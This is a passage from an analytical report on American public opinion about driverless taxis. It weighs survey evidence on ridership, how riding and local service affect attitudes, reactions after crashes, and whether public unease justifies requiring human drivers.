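| Pew | February 2026 | 5% |
| Arizona State University researchers | February and March 2026 | 7% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 4% |

Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State used a sample of 8,567 adults, so chance accounts for little of the gap between their 7% and Pew's 5%. The pattern isn't due to growth over time either, since the earliest survey has the highest figure and the latest has the lowest.

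Gallup's 10%, about 27 million adults, is almost certainly too high if "driverless" means that nobody is at the wheel. If half of Waymo's 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 were driven with passengers, that would be five miles for each of these people, or roughly one short trip. Friends sometimes share a taxi and other companies have carried passengers, which would allow for more riders. But Waymo has many regular customers, some of its riders are children or foreign tourists, and it had driven far fewer miles by October 2025. Even Pew's 5%, about 13 million people, would allow for few regular customers.

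The most likely explanation is that some people count other kinds of rides. A passenger in a friend's Tesla may have seen the steering wheel turn by itself and considered the car driverless, though the friend was responsible for watching the road. Others may have ridden in a test car with a safety driver or in an automated airport shuttle. Polls that ask about "self-driving" cars could encourage this, since that term fits a car with someone in the driver's seat more easily than "driverless" does.

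Respondents' mistakes also distort survey results more when the experience is rare. Suppose that 3% of adults have ridden in a driverless car, and that 3% of everyone else says yes by accident or through misunderstanding. The survey would then report about 6%, and about half of the people it counted as riders would never have been in one. The same mistakes would hardly affect a question that divides people evenly. Polls that describe what riders think also need careful reading, because some of the people they count as riders may never have ridden in a driverless car.

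A local survey gives another reason to doubt the higher figures. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride-hailing service. Los Angeles is one of Waymo's main markets, so it would be odd if the national share were twice as high. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey asked about recent use and much of the county is far from the streets Waymo serves.

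A pollster could get a better estimate by also asking which company ran the car, in which city, and whether anyone was in the driver's seat. A respondent who names Uber in Ohio in 2019 has probably misunderstood the original question.

### Why ridership can grow while opinion stays the same

The use of driverless cars has changed far more than any of the attitudes toward them. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and more than five times as many by the middle of 2026. JD Power's confidence index was 39 both near the start of that period and at the end of it.

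This is possible because a taxi company needs only a small part of the public as customers. Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026. If customers averaged four rides each, there were about 380,000 of them, or a little over 1% of the state's adults. Nationally, 7% of adults told Pew they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, which amounts to about 19 million people. Many of them live far from any service, but the number of cars and cities probably limits Waymo's growth more than the discomfort reported by 71% of adults does.

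Rising ridership is weak evidence that the public has accepted driverless taxis, because total rides would double if existing customers rode twice as often. Polls about fear are equally weak evidence of future ridership, because they count a retired farmer in Nebraska the same as a San Francisco commuter who has the app.

People who will never ride in driverless cars still influence whether companies get permission to operate them, because they share the streets with the cars and vote. In New York, Governor Hochul's plan to allow driverless services outside the city failed because it lacked support in the legislature.

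## What changes people's minds, and how much their unease should count

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) surveyed 773 people in five American cities who had ridden in or seen a driverless taxi, along with 3,000 people nationally. Two surveys from early 2026 also compared riders with everyone else: a Pew poll, which Bishop describes, and the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car*.

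| Survey | Measure | Have ridden | Haven't ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident about riding in a self-driving car | 76% | 20% nationally, 34% in cities with driverless taxis |
| Bishop, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding in one | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding in one alone | 72% | 21% |

Pew's figure for riders is probably lower because it leaves out people who would be only somewhat comfortable.

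### Willing people ride first

People who already like the idea of driverless cars are more likely to ride in one, so these gaps don't prove that riding changes minds. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one. Younger people and men also feel more comfortable with the cars.

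This could explain the whole gap. In a group of 1,000 adults, 245 might be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car and 755 not. If 50 of the comfortable people and 20 of the others take a ride, and nobody changes their mind, 71% of the riders will be comfortable and 21% of the non-riders. Batur and Pendyala found almost exactly these percentages.

An earlier survey in Phoenix and San Francisco, JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023), asked riders directly whether a ride had changed their trust. Of the riders, 47% said they had gained trust, 2% had lost it, and 51% had already trusted the cars highly and still did. The 47% is better evidence that rides persuade people, but it relies on memory, and someone who enjoyed a ride may remember having been more nervous than they were. Riding also didn't seem to convince people that the software was a better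 driver, since nearly 60% of riders, and a similar share of non-riders, thought a driverless taxi drove no better than a person.

### Asking the same people before and after

*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoided relying on people's memories by questioning them before and after their first ride in an automated car. Thirty people in Guangzhou took a 40-minute trip through city traffic in a commercial taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. Their average trust rose by 0.74 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Men also became more willing to use and pay for such taxis, but women's willingness did not clearly change.

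Studies of other automated vehicles also found that people's trust or attitudes improved after they tried one. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), 31 drivers used an automated car in real traffic for the first time, and their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) found that 27 people had better attitudes after a test ride in a level 2 car, which a driver must supervise.

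These studies are small, and those with driverless cars or first-time drivers had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without a ride. Two researchers sat in the Guangzhou taxi with each participant, which may have made the trip feel safer or encouraged polite answers. The participants were all between 18 and 36 and had agreed to go. The results may not apply to the 43% of Americans who told Pew they would be "not at all" comfortable, since few of them would volunteer.

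The effect also depends on how the ride goes, and every trip in Guangzhou went smoothly. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) surveyed 161 people before and after a trip in an automated shuttle and found that abrupt braking lowered their opinion of its comfort. People with long commutes or high incomes were more doubtful than others at first, but their opinion improved after a good ride. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users said their early worries faded as they took more rides without trouble, though they trusted the cars less in bad weather or complicated traffic.

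A city could measure how a ride in a driverless taxi affects people's comfort with the technology by offering free rides to a random half of 2,000 residents and questioning all 2,000 six months later. Suppose half of those offered a ride take one, and 35% of everyone offered a ride ends up comfortable, compared with 25% of the other group. Only half the people offered a ride took one, so the 10-point difference between the groups means that a ride raised comfort by about 20 percentage points among those who accepted. The comparison includes people who declined because those who accept may already be more comfortable with driverless taxis.

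### Living near a service

People who live near driverless taxis but haven't ridden in one make a useful comparison, because they didn't choose to have the cars on their streets. In JD Power's 2024 survey, they were more confident than the national sample (34% to 20%). Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a larger gap in a 2026 poll of more than 3,000 consumers. In Waymo's service areas, 52% thought driverless taxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere, and 30% of parents would let their children ride in one, compared with 12%.

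But the companies chose which cities to serve, and city residents are more favourable even where there is no service. When YouGov polled Americans in late 2024, 40% of people in cities supported allowing driverless taxis where they lived, compared with 24% in rural areas. Waymo then served only a few cities, so most of those city residents had no driverless taxis nearby. This 16-point gap is nearly as large as the 18-point gap in the poll Kothari reports. In July 2025, the Marist Poll found that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a driverless taxi, compared with 3% to 14% in smaller places. A fairer test would compare a city such as Phoenix with one that has no service but is similar in size and in its residents' ages and incomes.

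Another way to deal with this is to follow one city over time. Uber began testing automated cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, and BikePGH, a local cycling and walking group, surveyed residents in 2017 and 2019 (*AV Survey Results 2019*, 2019). Between the surveys, the share who had been near an automated car while walking rose from 35% to 60%, according to MediaPost. Yet the share of cyclists who felt safe sharing the road with the cars hardly changed, going from just under 60% to 61.4%, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bike Pittsburgh survey* (2019).

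Just seeing more of the cars therefore did little to make the cyclists feel safer, though a fatal crash in another city between the two surveys may have cancelled out an improvement. The Western Pennsylvania Regional Data Center notes that the group found its 2019 respondents through its own blog, website and email list, so they may not be typical of Pittsburgh. Both surveys took place after testing began, so neither shows what people thought before the cars arrived.

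### San Francisco and Los Angeles

Opinion has changed most clearly in San Francisco. In August 2023, a concert audience there booed when the host thanked Waymo for its sponsorship, according to The Japan Times (2023). Driverless cars had recently stalled and blocked traffic, one had driven into wet cement, and another had crashed into a fire engine that was heading to an emergency. A month later, 44% of the city's voters supported allowing driverless passenger services and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, support had risen to 67% and opposition had fallen to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025).

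GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomes the cars, but its question was neutral, and the polling firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters for the second poll. A rise of 23 percentage points is far too large to be chance. The national trend can't explain it either. YouGov found that national support had also risen since September 2023, but only to 32% by late 2024, so a 23-point rise would have had to start from 9%.

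It is harder to say what did cause the change. GrowSF credits familiarity and Waymo's safety record, and the most common reason supporters gave, at 30%, was that the cars were safer than human drivers. But the poll didn't separate riders from non-riders. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) also attributes some of the earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise, which lost its permits a few weeks after the first poll. Cruise's absence may partly explain why voters liked driverless taxis more in 2025.

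In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters, 42% thought self-driving cars were a good thing, 18% had a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit. The 42% doesn't show that support had fallen from the 67% in GrowSF's poll, because GrowSF's question had no option for mixed feelings. The two polls would agree if about two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings would allow the cars when they had to choose. The Chronicle's poll came after the December 2025 power cut that left Waymo's cars blocking intersections, so opinion evidently didn't collapse after that failure.

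The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey can't show what Los Angeles residents thought about driverless taxis before Waymo opened to the public there in November 2024. Its director, Kyla Thomas, added questions about them only in 2026, according to LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*. Los Angeles should otherwise provide better evidence than San Francisco, because the survey returns to the same panel of residents. *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-4* (Thomas, Sandlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel of about 2,100 adults from randomly selected households.

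The 2026 LABarometer survey shows that more than a year of Waymo's service hadn't persuaded most residents that driverless taxis were safe from accidents. Only 9% rated them as safe or very safe, the lowest share for any kind of transport, compared with 12% for Uber and Lyft and 27% for private vehicles. Residents were more positive about safety from harassment and crime, for which 23% rated driverless taxis as safe, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. That gap was much larger among women (21% to 13%) than among men (25% to 23%).

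The earlier waves do help answer a different question, whether Waymo is taking customers from Uber and Lyft. The share of residents using ride-hailing with a driver fell from about 32% in USC Dornsife's *Topline Results* (2025) to 28% a year later, and Thomas wondered whether Waymo was responsible. But the share was 44% in USC Dornsife's *The Mobility Report* (2020), so most of the decline came before Waymo could have caused it. If the next wave repeats the driverless questions, researchers can check whether people who take their first driverless ride in the meantime change their answers more than their neighbours do. Only 5% of the panel has ridden so far, though, so there may be too few riders to detect any but a large effect.

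### After a crash

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of Americans' views on automated cars that was already under way when the Tempe crash happened in March 2018. The survey began about two weeks before the crash and ended six weeks after it, at the end of April, with 1,409 responses. After the crash, people's general impression of the cars, their trust, their acceptance and their sense of safety all fell significantly. The first three recovered in about a month, but the sense of safety was still below its earlier level when the survey ended.

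Different people answered before and after the crash, so some of the change could reflect who happened to respond each week. AAA's polls suggest that the crash raised fear of riding by less than 10 points, since the last figure before the crash was unusually low.

The polls show no lasting drop in confidence in driverless cars after the Cruise crash in October 2023. AAA found slightly less fear in January 2024 than a year before. More Americans told YouGov in late 2024 than in September 2023 that they were willing to try a driverless car and that they believed the cars were safe. Opinion in San Francisco, where the crash happened, became much more favourable. But the earliest of these polls came three months after the crash, so a drop that faded as quickly as most of the one after Tempe would have ended by then.

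Opinion may have recovered partly because the companies' cars left the road. Uber stopped its tests after the Tempe crash. When its cars returned to Pittsburgh in July 2018, people drove them manually, according to BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The mayor had asked for a speed limit of 25 mph in automated mode, and the city issued voluntary guidelines. California suspended Cruise within weeks of its crash. The polls therefore don't show how people would react if a company had a serious crash and kept operating as before. They also cover only two crashes, each of which injured or killed one person. A software fault that killed people in several cities on the same day might change opinion for much longer.

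### Worries that a safe ride doesn't answer

A passenger who arrives safely has learned something about how the car drives, but not about what will happen to taxi drivers. If anything, a smooth ride is a reason to worry more about their jobs, because it shows that the car can do the work.

UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes Behram Wali's study of 4,631 adults whom Pew surveyed in November 2021. About 85% expected widespread driverless cars to put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work. More than 46% expected the cars to widen the gap between rich and poor, while about 6% expected them to narrow it. People with more education, higher incomes or more knowledge of the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect these economic harms, so familiarity doesn't seem to remove the worry. Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless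 taxi when Pew ran the survey, but YouGov's May 2026 poll found that job losses were still among the most commonly named disadvantages.

People also worry about more than the ride itself. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) lists data privacy and jobs alongside poor driving as reasons for continued resistance. In the Chronicle's report, the city's former transport chief, Jeffrey Tumlin, complains about congestion and cars that park in bike lanes. He expects empty cars to add to traffic, and more traffic can cause crashes even when the driverless cars aren't at fault.

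In Batur and Pendyala's survey, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to consider AI-powered transport more reliable and to support public investment in it. But three in four Americans wanted to be able to take control of the car if something went wrong, and an equal share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want both, so these demands will probably not fade as more people ride.

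### Does unease justify requiring a driver?

People who want a human in every driverless car might appeal to public opinion like this:

1. The public is uneasy about driverless cars.
2. People may refuse risks that others impose on them.
3. The law should therefore require a human driver.

The conclusion follows only if a driver would reduce the risk or the unease enough to be worth the cost. Each part of the argument also needs more precision than polls usually provide.

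**Nationally, the public is uneasy about driverless cars.** The relevant measure is how people feel about sharing the streets with them, not riding in them, since nobody has to ride. Only 22% of Americans told Batur and Pendyala that they would be comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car, and 66% told YouGov in 2024 that they would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city that had them. But most of these people have no driverless cars nearby, and in San Francisco, which does, most voters support the service.

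Some of the unease comes from mistaken beliefs. Most Americans think an average human driver is safer than a self-driving car, but Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) argue that people demand extremely safe self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. A woman who thinks she drives better than 90% of people has little reason to be impressed by a car that beats the average. Shariff and colleagues also find such biases very hard to overcome and warn that they could delay cars that would save lives.

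A mistaken belief is a poor basis for a law, but officials shouldn't dismiss all unease as a mistake. Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough to prove that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and its record is weak evidence about other companies' cars. People can also know the figures and still disagree about what matters. *Death by automation* (Huang, Van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) examines whether people weigh deaths caused by automated cars differently from deaths caused by ordinary cars. Suppose driverless cars would kill five people a year in a city where human drivers would kill ten. Someone who preferred the human drivers only because they weighed the deaths differently would have to consider each death caused by software more than twice as bad. That seems hard to defend to the families of the five additional people killed, but it is a judgement about values, so better crash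 data wouldn't refute it.

Fear is also a harm in itself. If an elderly man stops walking to the shops because he is afraid of driverless cars, he is worse off even if they would never have hit him. Residents may also notice problems that the official figures leave out, as they did when driverless cars got in the way of fire engines without causing a crash.

A serious objection to driverless taxis is that people are entitled to refuse risks imposed on them. A passenger accepts the risk when she orders the taxi, but a pedestrian never agreed to it. However, human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without their agreement, and if everyone could veto every such risk, nobody could drive.

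A more reasonable version of the objection is that people may refuse *additional* risk. Whether driverless taxis add any depends on what they replace. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians per mile than human drivers, so if its taxis replace human-driven cars, a pedestrian is probably safer, even allowing for the extra miles the taxis drive empty. The pedestrian's objection is stronger if the taxis replace buses, if the company has no safety record, or if the cars are worse than human drivers in a situation that matters to her, such as passing a school bus.

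Refusing the cars imposes risks too. Suppose a city's driverless taxis would drive 50 million miles a year with passengers and another 50 million empty. At Waymo's rate, they would have about 67 injury crashes, compared with about 188 if people made the same trips in ordinary cars. Each year of delay would then cause about 120 more injury crashes, and those victims wouldn't have consented either. The number of deaths is less certain, and the crash estimate would be smaller if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. A law requiring a driver could have much the same effect as a ban by making each ride more expensive.

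Since not every individual can have a veto, the best version of the premise is about democratic control. Residents share the streets, so they should collectively have some say in who uses them. Three in four Americans agree that communities should have a say, but that doesn't show what those communities would decide. A majority in San Francisco would probably let the cars operate without drivers, while a majority in a smaller or more sceptical city might refuse.

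It also matters which community decides. California's state agencies, rather than San Francisco, decide which passenger services Waymo may offer. With a single set of state rules, a taxi doesn't need a different permit for each city, but a city can end up with cars that most of its residents oppose. A reasonable compromise would be for the state to judge whether the cars are safe enough, while cities control matters such as pickup places, access to busy streets and the number of empty cars. Even a local majority should have to give reasons before it takes away a service that, for example, lets blind residents travel alone.

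The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a driver would relieve people's worries, because people worry about different things and a driver would help with only some of them.

| Worry | Would a driver help? | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The car makes a dangerous mistake | Sometimes, if she is alert and has time to react | Stricter testing and a stop button |
| The car blocks a fire engine | Yes, she could move it | A staffed hotline and the power to order cars out of an area |
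| Drivers lose their jobs | Yes, for as long as the rule lasts | Retraining or payments to drivers |
| The gap between rich and poor grows | Only slightly | Taxes and benefits |
| The company records its passengers | No | Limits on what it may record and keep |
| A driver harasses a passenger | No, this worry would return | Leaving the seat empty |
| Residents had no say | No | A vote or public hearing before the service starts |

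Legislators are already considering some of the alternatives. GrowSF reports that in July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin proposed federal rules that would require companies to run live emergency hotlines and quickly bar their cars from areas that emergency crews mark off. Wali recommends retraining and stronger social safety nets to deal with job losses. These remedies might fail in practice, but each targets a particular worry without requiring a person in every car.

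Three in four people want to be able to take over the car, which is different from wanting a company employee to sit in it, so the finding supports requiring a driver less than it seems to. A passenger may be drunk, blind or too young to drive, so giving every passenger manual control could easily cause more crashes than it prevented. A button that makes the car pull over would give passengers some control without requiring them to drive. The survey also didn't measure what people would pay for control, or whether they would still want it if it made the car less safe.

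YouGov found that most Americans would prefer a human driver at the same price and convenience. They can act on that preference without a law as long as taxis with drivers are still available. If driverless taxis became so cheap that the others disappeared, people would lose that choice. A city might then have a reason to subsidise some human-driven taxis, especially for passengers who need help getting in, though this wouldn't be a reason to require a driver in every car.

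Some polls ask more directly about requiring a human. *California Voter Attitudes Toward AB 316* (Metz and Del Puppo, 2023), a memo published by the Teamsters union, reports broad support among 1,007 likely voters for requiring human safety operators in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Metz and Del Puppo work for FM3, which later found two-thirds support for driverless taxis in San Francisco. The results don't conflict, because people may reasonably be more cautious about a heavy lorry on a motorway than about a taxi in a city, but neither poll shows what the public wants for all automated vehicles. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reports that people in Texas support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies, which doesn't necessarily mean they want a driver on board.

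Public unease makes a better case for a temporary requirement. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* trusted driverless taxis more when they knew the cars had been tested in stages, starting in limited areas with safety operators on board. Government oversight also contributed to their trust. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, similarly recommends in JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) that cities and states move deliberately, set clear conditions and expand only where the evidence supports it. A city could require operators for a new company's first few million miles, publish every crash and operator intervention, and hold a public hearing before the company removed the operators. Residents could then influence the decision and would know what evidence would end the requirement.
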